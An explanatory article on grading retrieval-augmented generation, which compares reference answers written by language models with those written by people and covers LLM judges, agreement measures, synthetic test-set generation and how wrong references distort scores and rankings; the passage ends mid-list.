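# Reference answers written by language models and by people in the grading of retrieval-augmented generation

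## How answers built on retrieved documents are graded

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. This lets the model use material that was not in its training data or has changed since training, such as a company's internal manuals or last week's news. Developers can change almost every part of such a system, from the search index to the wording of the prompt, and after each change they want to know whether the answers improved. They commonly check by comparing the answers with a set of reference answers prepared in advance. Language models now write many of these reference answers and often do the comparing as well.

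### From question to answer

Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025, *SIGIR 2025*) report on the LiveRAG Challenge, a contest for RAG systems, and include a few of its test questions. One is about the main symptoms of fungal toenail infections. A RAG system handles it roughly as follows.

1. Before any question arrives, the developers split the document collection into short passages and build a search index over them.
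2. A program turns the question into a search query, which may simply be the question itself.
3. The retriever, which is the search component, returns the passages that match the query best.
4. The generator, which is the language model, receives an instruction, the question and those passages, and writes the answer.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) writes the last two steps as C = R(x) and y = G(τ, q, C). The retriever R takes the search query x and returns a set of passages C. The generator G then produces the answer y from the instruction τ, the question q and the passages C, with no access to the rest of the collection. In the LiveRAG contest, the collection held 15 million web pages, and most teams passed only three to ten passages to the generator. If none of these came from the page about toenails, the model had to decline to answer or rely on what it had learned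 in training.

In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) list seven ways an answer built on retrieved documents can fail. It may leave out something relevant, add something irrelevant, distort a passage or cite the wrong one. It may also answer when the passages contain no answer, decline when they do contain one, or decline correctly and then add unrelated material. Muller and colleagues also found no consensus on grading criteria, so a good score on one benchmark may be only weakly related to a good score on another.

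### The grading procedure and its three roles

A grader receives a question, a reference answer (the stored answer that counts as correct) and a candidate answer (the one from the system under test). It compares the two answers and returns a score. In current work the grader is usually a language model with written instructions, which researchers often call an "LLM judge".

The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) is a good example of the simplest design. The grader receives the question, the reference answer, a list of other acceptable answers and the candidate answer, and must reply with one word, CORRECT or INCORRECT. The instructions allow different spellings, different date formats and extra detail that does not contradict the reference. A candidate that offers several answers without choosing between them counts as incorrect.

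Grading involves three roles: the writer of the reference, the system under test and the grader. A human reference is written by a person. A generated reference is written by a language model and checked by nobody. A verified reference is drafted by a model, then checked and, where necessary, corrected by a person. The procedure allows one model to fill two or all three of the roles.

For LIT-RAGBench, three native Japanese speakers created 114 questions about invented companies and products, so that no model could answer from memory. They used GPT-5 as a drafting aid, and two of the three reviewed every item, so the references are verified. GPT-4.1 then compared each candidate answer with its reference and returned 1 if the two were consistent and 0 if not. The final score is the average of the shares of 1s in five categories. Fifteen models took the test, including GPT-5, which came first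 with 0.872, and GPT-4.1, which therefore graded its own answers. Because people reviewed the drafts, GPT-5's result is not evidence that it benefited from helping to write them, but the design cannot rule that out.

In the LiveRAG challenge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and reference answers and graded the teams' answers, which the teams had to generate with a different model, Falcon3-10B (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, *LiveRAG*, 2025). *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviews 63 papers and leaves open whether evaluation suffers when a single model writes the questions, answers them and grades its own answers.

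### Why counting shared words was not enough

A program can grade short answers without a language model. In an example from Brehme and colleagues, the question is "What is the capital of Switzerland?" and the reference answer is "Bern", so the program only has to check whether the candidate answer is the same string. This method, called exact matching, works for names, numbers, and yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

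Exact matching fails when the answer is a sentence, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Overlap measures were the first remedy. ROUGE and BLEU count the word sequences that the candidate and reference share, while BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The simplest word-overlap score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. If the reference is "The capital of Switzerland is Bern", the correct answer "Bern" gets an F1 of only 0.29, while the wrong answer "The capital of Switzerland is Zurich" gets 0.83.

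Longer answers make this worse. The LiveRAG reference for the toenail question names five signs: thickened nails, white or yellowish-brown discolouration, dry or ragged nails, a foul smell and an unusual shape. An answer could give all five in other words and share few words with the reference besides "nails". *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) calls ROUGE and BLEU insufficient for open-ended answers, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) rates correctness checks by a language model as more robust than exact matching when paraphrase is common. By late 2024 the change was well under way, and 41 of the papers that Brehme and colleagues reviewed used a model as grader. Only six studies had compared such graders with human ones, and all six found a positive correlation, which even a fairly inaccurate grader could show.

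A model grader still needs rules. One question in LIT-RAGBench asked for a data capacity in gigabytes. Some models answered "500 MB" where the reference had "0.5 GB", which was an error under the benchmark's criteria but could reasonably have been accepted under another benchmark's.

A single verdict of correct or incorrect is also a poor measure of a long answer that is partly right, so some graders work claim by claim. In LiveRAG, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the reference answer into separate claims and sorted them into direct, useful and useless ones. It gave each direct or useful claim 1 if the candidate answer implied it, 0 if the candidate was silent and −1 if the candidate contradicted it. *Coverage* is the weighted average of these marks, with a weight of 0.7 on the direct claims and 0.3 on the useful ones. *Relatedness* is the number of direct claims in the candidate divided by its total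 number of direct and useless claims. The correctness score is the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, which the organisers rescaled to run from −1 to 2.

Suppose all five toenail signs count as direct claims, and a candidate answer gives three of them and adds one useless remark. The reference has no useful claims, so the direct ones get the full weight. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6, relatedness is 3/4 = 0.75, and their harmonic mean is 0.67.

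### Grading without a reference

Developers of a new system often have no reference answers. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to grade answers without them. To measure faithfulness, a language model splits the candidate answer into statements and checks each one against the retrieved passages. The score is the fraction of statements that the passages support. To measure relevance, the model writes several questions that the answer could be answering, and a program computes how similar these are to the original question. In a test on 50 Wikipedia pages, annotators chose the better of two answers, and the Ragas scores picked the same one in 95% of cases for faithfulness and 78% for relevance. The faithfulness comparison was probably easy, though, because one of the two answers came from a model that had not been given the page.

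Faithfulness also differs from correctness. An answer that repeats an outdated page word for word is perfectly faithful but may be wrong. The LiveRAG organisers scored both. In the second session of the contest, the team that came last of thirteen on correctness came second on faithfulness, less than 0.001 behind the leader.

The amount of material given to the grader varies widely. In *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026), a test set on French parliamentary debates, one version of the grader compared the candidate answer with a reference answer, and another compared it with the source documents behind the question. The second version agreed with human assessors on all 20 answers they had marked correct, but much less often on those they had marked incorrect. The grader in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) received only the question and the answer, so it could only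 rate how plausible the answer looked. It gave marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, faithfulness and other qualities that its prompt named without defining.

### Cohen's kappa: agreement on single answers

To find out whether a model grader is any good, researchers usually have people grade some of the same answers. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two graders who both mark most answers correct will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa removes that part. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

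κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe the share to expect by chance. Suppose a person and a model grade the same 100 answers:

| | Model: correct | Model: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 70 | 5 |
| Person: incorrect | 15 | 10 |

The person and the model agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.80. The person marked 75 answers correct and the model marked 85. Two graders marking at random in those proportions would both mark an answer correct with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and both mark it incorrect with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.675. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that marked all 100 answers correct would agree with this person 75% of the time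 but have a kappa of 0.

### Kendall's tau: agreement on the order of systems

Often the single answers matter less than the question of which system is best. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same systems agree. It looks at every possible pair of systems and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order and the pairs that they put in opposite order:

τ = (same − opposite) / (number of pairs)

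Kendall's tau compares two rankings of n systems across all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the complete reverse of the other. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a variant, tau-b, that adjusts the denominator when systems tie.

The LiveRAG results supply an example. Human annotators and the model grader both scored the leading teams on the same 105 questions, and these are the four that the annotators placed highest:

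| Team | Human score | Human rank | Model score | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT-ADMS | 7.71 | 1 | 1.121 | 3 |
| RAGtifier | 7.35 | 2 | 1.140 | 1 |
| UDInfo | 7.24 | 3 | 1.110 | 4 |
| Magikarp | 7.08 | 4 | 1.122 | 2 |

Four systems make six pairs. Both rankings put RMIT-ADMS above UDInfo, RAGtifier above UDInfo and RAGtifier above Magikarp. They disagree on the order of RMIT-ADMS and RAGtifier, RMIT-ADMS and Magikarp, and UDInfo and Magikarp. Tau is therefore (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. This matters little, because the four model scores lie within 0.03 of each other on a scale with a range of three points. Over all thirteen teams with human scores, the rankings agree on 61 of the 78 pairs and disagree on 17, which gives a tau of 0.56. Carmel and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between the same two sets of scores. Pearson correlation takes the size of the gaps into account,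 so the clear lead of the top four over the other nine raises it considerably, whereas tau gives a narrow swap the same weight as a wide one.

Tau equals twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus 1 (*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, 2024). *ARES* (2023), a framework for grading RAG systems, sets its threshold for success at a tau of 0.9, which means that 95% of pairs are in the same order. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* describes an early automatic grader that ranked 41 systems from a 1999 contest. Its ranking had a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking, which used three human assessors per question. Rankings from a single human assessor per question did not match the official ranking perfectly either, with an average tau of 0.956.

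### Getting the score right and getting the order right

If a grader scores every system ten points too high, tau is still 1 because the systems are still ranked correctly. A developer choosing between two retrievers can still pick the better one, but a hospital that wants to know whether a system answers 90% of patients' questions correctly gets an inflated figure.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, scored the same answers with GPT-5 as grader and with word-overlap F1, using short reference answers written by human experts for both. Three models each answered 150 questions about research papers under four conditions; one provided whole papers, and the other three provided passages retrieved in different ways. GPT-5's scores were 0.08 to 0.23 higher than the F1 scores for every model and condition. Within each model, however, the two methods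 never ranked two conditions in opposite order, so either could have been used to find the best condition for a given model.

Comparisons between models were less stable. When GPT-5 graded the answers, Nemotron, the weakest of the three models, scored 0.523 with whole papers, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.497 with a few retrieved passages. F1 reversed the order, giving Nemotron 0.375 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.388. Both gaps are small, and GPT-5's scores have a margin of error of about 0.07, so neither order is secure. Errors in the absolute scores can change the ranking only if they affect some systems more than others, as when a grader favours answers from its own model.

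## How a language model writes questions and reference answers

A team that wants to test a RAG system on its own documents needs questions about them, and before launch it usually has none. Brehme and colleagues counted 87 public test sets, but these are a poor substitute because the popular ones cover public knowledge, which a language model may have learned in training and can then repeat without retrieving anything.

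People can write the questions and answers, but this costs more than using a language model. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) used 94 question-answer pairs about a software product, for which an expert had sorted real user questions and corrected the answers. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) surveyed 89 students for a university chatbot and collected 322 questions. Google's Gemini Notebook produced 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents at almost no cost.

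A model can also write a new set of questions and answers whenever the documents change, and it covers pages that few users ask about. If the documents are confidential, a team can run an open model on its own machines, though the set may still reveal private details. *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation* (2025) describes a pipeline of several language-model agents meant to balance privacy against variety.

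### The procedure and what each step fixes

Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, call the usual method "generate then filter". It runs roughly like this:

1. A program draws a sample of documents from the collection.
2. It cuts them into passages.
3. A language model receives one passage and writes a question about it, then an answer based on the same passage.
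4. A filter discards weak pairs.
5. The program stores the question, the answer and a pointer to the source passage.

Es and colleagues made their 50 Wikipedia questions this way, without a separate filter. They gave ChatGPT the introduction of each page and six rules for the question. Among other things, the text had to answer the question fully, and the question had to be moderately difficult and avoid phrases such as "provided context". They then used a second prompt to get an answer based on the same introduction.

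Sampling determines which documents the questions cover. A random draw is as likely to pick an obscure page as one that everybody asks about. The sample can also be very small. Van Elburg and colleagues had GPT-4o write five questions on each of 20 documents, and in their largest collection those 20 came from 29,987. They also set a minimum length of 500 words for documents in that collection, so no questions came from shorter ones.

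When a model writes each question from a passage in the collection, every question has an answer there. The resulting set therefore never tests whether a system declines to answer when the collection holds no answer. By contrast, Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of the students' questions to a single page. Filice and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their experiments because it is too hard to guarantee that no document in a large collection contains the answer.

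The passage also limits the reference answer, which omits anything the other documents could add. It influences the question's wording too. Filice and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the Amazon's "average discharge". A question close to the source asks for the average discharge of the Amazon river, while someone who has never read the sentence might ask how much water runs through the river.

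A search engine ranks the source document much higher when the question's wording is similar to the document's. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions, about half with wording similar to the source document and half with distant wording. They ran a keyword search for each question and computed mean average precision, which is 1 if the source always ranks first and decreases as it ranks lower. The score was 0.557 for the similar questions and 0.201 for the distant ones.

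### What the filters catch and miss

The best-known filter is round-trip consistency, which has two versions, one of which repeats the answering step. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) established the idea, and *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) applied it with GPT-4. GPT-4 receives its own question and the passage, but not its earlier answer, and the filter keeps the pair only if the new answer matches the old one. This removes ambiguous questions and some wrong answers, but it doesn't catch an error that the model makes both times.

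The other version repeats the search. In *Promptagator*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) submitted each generated question as a search query and kept the question only if its source passage ranked first. Most of the rejected questions they looked through either were so general that they matched many documents or contained invented details, but some were good questions for which the search had ranked another document higher.

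That kind of loss is built into the method because the filter uses only the rank of the source passage. The rank is poor when the question is bad, but also when the question is sound and the search is too weak to rank the passage highly. If each question has one source document, mean average precision cannot be lower than the share of questions for which that document came first. The scores from Fensore and colleagues therefore imply that, with their keyword search, keeping only those questions would have removed at least 80% of the distantly worded questions and at least 44% of the closely worded ones.

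This was acceptable for Dai and colleagues because they were making training data for a search model, and filtering improved the results on 8 of 11 test collections. But *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) reports that the answering version of the filter threw away questions with good answers, and that generating two questions for every answer made up for some of the loss. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) also warns that high-quality pairs may be too difficult for the filtering model.

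Filtering does more damage in a test set, because it removes the questions that would have separated a good search from a mediocre one. Suppose a team has 100 sound questions. Search A puts the right passage first for 70 of them and search B for 75, and both succeed on 60. If the team keeps only the questions on which A succeeds, 70 remain. A then scores 100% and B scores 86% (60 of 70), although B did better on the original 100.

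Many teams use a language model as a critic, instead of a round trip or in addition to one. In DataMorgana, the generator built by Filice and colleagues, the model writes three candidate pairs per document, and a filtering step checks whether each question makes sense without the document, fits the requested type and has an answer faithful to the source. For *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), a test set of questions on text, tables and images, GPT-4.1 wrote the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro verified the answers against the source, so that the results would not depend entirely on one model's tendencies. Such a critic can find unsupported claims, but it cannot detect that a reference answer omits a point from a document outside its prompt.

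A critic can also remove questions for being too easy. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare generated search queries with the target paper's title and abstract, and deleted the 36.1% whose wording was too close. A round-trip filter would probably have kept most of these.

The last step is a human spot check, usually of a small sample. Fensore and colleagues had two annotators rate 110 of their 5,872 pairs. The annotators found 98.2% of the reference answers acceptable and 90.9% free of invented content, with moderate agreement on correctness (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). Such a check estimates the error rate but doesn't remove the errors. If the sample is typical, about 530 pairs in the full set contain invented content. Filice and colleagues checked about 200 questions by hand and found them close to perfect,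 but they judged only the text of the questions and their relevance to the document, and left a closer study of the answers for later.

### From Ragas and ARES to configurable generators

Ragas (2023) and ARES (2024) were the early tools. *ARES* gives FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model, a passage and a few example questions from the same field, and has it write question-answer pairs. It keeps a pair only if searching for the question returns the original passage first. It also generates wrong answers and picks irrelevant passages. ARES uses the pairs to train three small grading models, not as reference answers, and then corrects the models' scores with about 150 human labels.

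Ragas began as a set of scores that need no reference answers and later gained a question generator. In an early version, described in the guide *Synthetic Test Data generation* from Ragas, the tool writes a simple question and then has a model rewrite it so that it needs more reasoning, contains a condition or draws on several passages. According to the guide, this cuts developer time by 90%. A newer version, described in Ragas' *Testset Generation for RAG*, starts from a graph instead. A program extracts names and key phrases from each passage and links passages that share them. The model then writes a question of a chosen length and style about a group of linked passages, for example one that compares two companies' revenue growth.

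The generators of 2025 and 2026 give the developer more control over the mix of questions. Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* separates local questions, which a few stretches of text can answer, from global ones, which require reasoning over much of the collection. DataMorgana lets the developer describe types of users and questions in plain language and set how often each should occur. For every question, it draws one user type and one option from each list of question types, so a question might come from a patient who types a short search query in words unlike the document's. Four short lists of question types give 32 combinations. For the LiveRAG contest, Carmel and colleagues used seven lists, including one for spelling and grammar errors, and four kinds of user: novice, expert, researcher and journalist.

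This does make the questions more varied. Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with a plain prompt, using the same model for both, and with existing questions by people. They measured how many questions contain a four-word sequence that recurs in another question, and how similar the questions are in meaning on average:

| | Plain prompt | DataMorgana | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers: recurring sequence | 92.0% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
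| COVID-19 papers: similarity in meaning | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.182 |
| Wikipedia: recurring sequence | 53.3% | 14.0% | 35.7% |
| Wikipedia: similarity in meaning | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the question types. Without the user types, the share of recurring sequences in the COVID-19 set rose only to 40.1%.

But varied questions are not necessarily realistic. The human-written Wikipedia questions came from real users, who repeated their phrasing more than DataMorgana did but asked about a wider range of things. The COVID-19 questions are a weaker standard for realism because volunteers wrote them on request. A question also may not have the property its label names. When the annotators working with Fensore and colleagues sorted 60 questions into the fine-grained types, they reached only 28.6% agreement, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

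Wei and colleagues tested realism more directly. Their generator condenses a reviewer's comment on a paper into a short point, looks up five similar search queries written by people, and gives them to the model as examples. Annotators saw pairs of queries without knowing their origin and chose the one a researcher would be more likely to type into a search box. Against human queries, the generated ones tied in 78% of pairs, won 12% and lost 10%. Queries from a model without this procedure lost to human ones in 82% of pairs and won 10%.

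So a model can write convincing queries if it has real ones to imitate, which doesn't help a team that has none. The result also applies only to searches for machine-learning papers, not to reference answers. Models with default settings write much less convincing questions. In Kucia and Gawlik's comparison, the generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8. Rewriting the questions may not close the gap. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had a model turn generated questions about a Danish encyclopedia into keyword phrases, and the phrases still had a richer vocabulary than real users' queries.

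### When the reference is correct but incomplete

Suppose a library's website has three pages on renewing a loan: one explains how to do it online, another by phone, and the third at the desk. A generator draws the first page and writes the question "How can I renew a loan?" with the reference answer "Log in to your account on the website." The reference answer is true, and it could pass every filter described above.

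The table shows three correct candidate answers, each scored in two ways: by the harmonic mean of the two shares listed and by a one-word verdict that allows extra detail.

| Candidate answer | Reference covered | Candidate supported | Harmonic mean | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.0 | Correct |
| Online, by phone or at the desk | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | Correct |
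| By phone or at the desk | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0.0 | Incorrect |

The fullest answer loses half its score under one method and gains nothing under the other. The third candidate is the most useful answer for the reader without internet access, but it fails under both methods. This error also affects some systems more than others. A system that retrieves one page has a good chance of matching the reference, while a system that finds all three can include more in its answer and risks losing more of its score.

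The same gap affects the scoring of the search step, because the stored pointer marks only the first page as relevant. Brehme and colleagues describe this as a general problem with labelled sets, where a helpful document counts as a miss if nobody listed it. Some teams therefore attach keywords to each question and accept any passage that contains them. Wei and colleagues instead removed competing papers from the collection. For each query, they gathered similar papers, had a model read the 30 closest in full and left out any that also satisfied the query. That works for a collection built for testing, but a library that has three pages on renewals cannot delete two of them.

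Round-trip filtering helps a little by removing some of the general questions that many documents answer. The library question would still pass the filter whenever the search ranked the online page first. Questions based on several linked passages get fuller references, but they cover only what the linked passages contain. A reference based on a single passage can miss part of the answer. For example, one of the human-written references that van Elburg and colleagues used answers how many state parks Virginia has, giving six for 1936 and 38 for 2016. A model given only a passage on the founding of the park system would have written "six".

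## What a wrong reference does to a grade, and when graders ignore the reference

If the reference answer on Virginia's state parks is the outdated "six", a grader that follows it marks "six" as correct and the right answer, 38, as incorrect.

A wrong reference can still lead to a correct verdict. If a system's answer is also wrong but differs from the reference, the grader correctly marks it incorrect. But a grader that follows a wrong reference will take credit away from right answers and give credit to wrong answers that contain the same error as the reference.

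### Fifteen faulty references in MT-Bench

MT-Bench is a popular set of two-question conversations for comparing chat models. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers to its mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked all 40 references and found 15 (37.5%) incorrect or inconsistent. An "inconsistent" reference reaches the right final answer through invalid reasoning, so fewer than 15 may have wrong final answers.

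One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 used the right formula but dropped a minus sign, which turned −3 − 3 into 3 − 3. Its reference answer therefore gives the area as 0 and adds that the three points lie on one line. The correct area is 3, so a grader that followed the reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

RAG test sets probably contain fewer errors of this kind, because a model that writes references for a RAG test receives the source passage, whereas GPT-4 had to solve the MT-Bench problems itself. Fensore and colleagues' annotators accepted nearly all of the generated references they checked. Even a low error rate matters if each error has a large effect on the grades, and the main experiment in *No Free Labels* measured that effect.

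### An experiment with 1,200 answers

Krumdick and colleagues needed answers that people had already judged right or wrong. They had analysts at a financial services company write BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions and reference answers on subjects such as lease accounting and bond yields. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. They also added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references.

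Six models then answered all 200 questions. The weakest was Google's small Gemma 2 2B, and the strongest on the finance questions was GPT-4o, with 68.1% right. Three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not sure". The analysts labelled the finance answers and shared the labelling of the MT-Bench answers with the researchers. An answer with even one wrong step counted as incorrect.

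The labels, which are public in the *No Free Labels* collection on Hugging Face, show that even specialists were often unsure. For instance, one of GPT-4o's answers in a conversation about pension plans received one "Correct" and two "Not sure" labels. The researchers left out the 164 answers whose three labels didn't produce a clear verdict.

Five of the six models also served as graders. Gemma did not, because it often failed to produce a verdict in the required format. In single grading, the graders marked one answer as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, they received a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and picked the one they judged correct. They saw each pair in both orders, and if a grader's choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

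For each task, the researchers varied the reference:

- no reference at all
- a reference that the grader had written itself and nobody had checked
- the human reference
- a wrong reference, which a person had made by editing the human one so that its final answer was false
- a random reference, which belonged to a different question

Whenever there was a reference, the prompt told the grader that it was always correct.

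The six models answered without retrieval, from what they had learned in training, and the graders had no documents either. Many RAG graders also work without the retrieved passages, but the results are less informative about graders that can read the source documents.

### Graders struggle with questions they cannot answer

The five graders had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each grader and the human labels in pairwise grading. The figures come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

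| Grader | Question answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Question answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
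| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

When GPT-4o graded with references it had written itself, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong (0.78 and 0.14 in the paper's first version). This is probably because a grader that gets a question wrong is likely to write a wrong reference and then compare both candidates with it. Writing a reference first helped in every case on questions the grader could answer, but on questions it got wrong, this was no better than having no reference, and kappa was slightly lower in four of the five cases.

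Human references reversed most of the drop in agreement, raising GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong to 0.83. In single grading, its kappa on those questions also rose, from 0.13 with its own references to 0.81 with human ones.

A good overall figure can hide this weakness. Over all questions, GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts reached an F1 of 0.82 without a reference, 0.86 with a reference it wrote itself and 0.95 with one written by a person. F1 here is calculated from the verdicts, not from shared words, and a score of 1 means that every verdict was right. The first two figures are this high largely because GPT-4o could answer about 70% of the questions itself. The same grader with the same prompt would do worse on a harder test set. A team that validates its grader on easy questions therefore learns little about how it will grade difficult ones, which often separate good systems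 from mediocre ones.

Krumdick and colleagues also conclude that a small grader with human references can do better than a large one without them. Their single-grading results support this. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o had 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own. The pairwise results support it only weakly. Qwen's F1 with human references was 0.85, between GPT-4o's 0.82 without a reference and 0.86 with its own. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 0.02, so neither difference is clear.

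A reference is also of limited use without a capable grader. The researchers used overlap measures to choose between the two answers in each pair by comparing both with the human reference. ROUGE reached a kappa of 0.26 and BLEU 0.15, well below the weakest model grader with the same references.

The design favours the human references in one way. The people who labelled the answers could see the human reference and were told to grade as if it were correct, even if they found an error in it. A model grader with the same reference would therefore agree with them more often, even where the reference was mistaken. Such mistakes were probably rare, because the analysts had verified every reference, but they did not catch every error. In one question about a loan, the appraised value is $550,750,000 but the reference starts from $550,744,248.99, a difference too small to change the final percentage.

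### Does it matter who wrote the reference?

Human references could have helped because they were correct or because people had written them, perhaps in a clearer style. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly according to the human labels and used its answers as references. Over all five graders, kappa on these questions was:

| Reference | Kappa |
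|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, judged correct by people | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The human references and the checked GPT-4o references differ by 0.08, and their margins of error (0.06 and 0.07) overlap. The checked references and the wrong ones differ by 0.40. Whether a reference was correct mattered much more than whether a person had written it, especially since the wrong references were edited human ones that kept much of their original style.

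Krumdick and colleagues infer from this that people can check a model's references instead of writing their own. This is plausible, but their comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer, which are the easier ones. On harder questions, people would have to notice and correct fluent but wrong drafts, and the experiment did not test how well they do this. The human references may also be slightly better, since overlapping margins of error do not prove that two figures are equal. The researchers also warn that a grader that uses its own model's references may favour that model's answers more strongly, even if the references are correct.

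A random reference did no measurable harm compared with having none. The graders seem to have ignored the irrelevant text and relied on what they knew, since kappa dropped to 0.09 on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Wrong references did far more damage because they looked like proper answers to the question, and they mainly caused graders to reject right answers.

The graders did not always follow the wrong references. If they had, they would have marked almost every answer incorrect, and kappa would have been close to 0 instead of 0.21. Most of the exceptions were reasoning errors, such as claiming that an answer agreed with the reference when it did not. In a few cases, GPT-4o overruled the reference. For example, one wrong reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o identified the mistake in its explanation and accepted the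 correct answer.

### How shared errors can reverse a ranking

Wrong references lower most systems' scores, and they can change the ranking when one system tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the references.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the references for 150 of them (15%) are wrong, and the grader follows every reference strictly. System A answers 80% of the questions correctly, whether the reference is right or wrong. When A and the reference are both wrong, A repeats the reference's error one time in ten. System B answers 75% of all questions correctly, but it has much in common with the model that wrote the references. Where the reference is wrong, B repeats the error 60% of the time and is right only 20% of the time.

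| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the reference is right (850 questions) | 680 | 720 |
| Right answers where the reference is wrong (150 questions) | 120 | 30 |
| Repeats of the reference's error | 3 | 90 |
| Other wrong answers where the reference is wrong | 27 | 30 |
| True score | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Measured score | 68.3% | 81.0% |

The grader gives credit for the first and third rows, so A scores 683 and B scores 810. A is five percentage points better than B, but it scores almost thirteen percentage points lower on the test.

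The distortion for any system is

measured score − true score = e × (s − r)

where e is the share of references that are wrong, s is the share of those questions on which the system repeats the reference's error, and r is the share of them on which the system is right. For A, this is 0.15 × (0.02 − 0.80) = −0.117, a loss of 11.7 points. For B, it is 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.06, a gain of 6 points.

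A's loss is larger than B's gain. Even if B made other mistakes instead of repeating the references' errors, it would score 72%, which is still higher than A. B fails most of the questions that have wrong references, so it has few right answers there for the grader to reject. So stopping the grader from rewarding shared errors would not be enough to restore the correct ranking, with A above B.

If the other rates stay the same, B overtakes A once about 4.2% of the references are wrong, well below 15%. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because the distortion depends on the share of wrong references, not their number. It would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

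These rates are invented, and one of them favors A, because wrong references are more common on questions that are hard for most systems. If A is still right on 80% of all questions but on only half of the 150 with wrong references, its measured score is about 73%. That is closer to its true 80% but still well below B's 81%.

It is harder to say how often real systems share errors with the reference writer. A system built on the same model is the obvious case, but two unrelated models can also make the same mistake if both read the same outdated page, which is a particular risk in RAG. If a model wrote the reference from an old page on opening hours, any system that retrieved that page would match the reference, while a system that found the current page would lose the point.

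### Swapping the reference to see whether the grader follows it

The example assumes that the grader follows its instruction to compare the candidate with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving graders references that contradicted well-known facts.

They took short-answer questions from four public datasets, with 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. SciQ covers science, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time.

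1. The researchers replaced the original reference with a false one. In a *random swap*, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same set, such as a person for a person. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 made up a wrong answer that could have been right.
2. They dropped any swapped reference that one of the graders considered correct.
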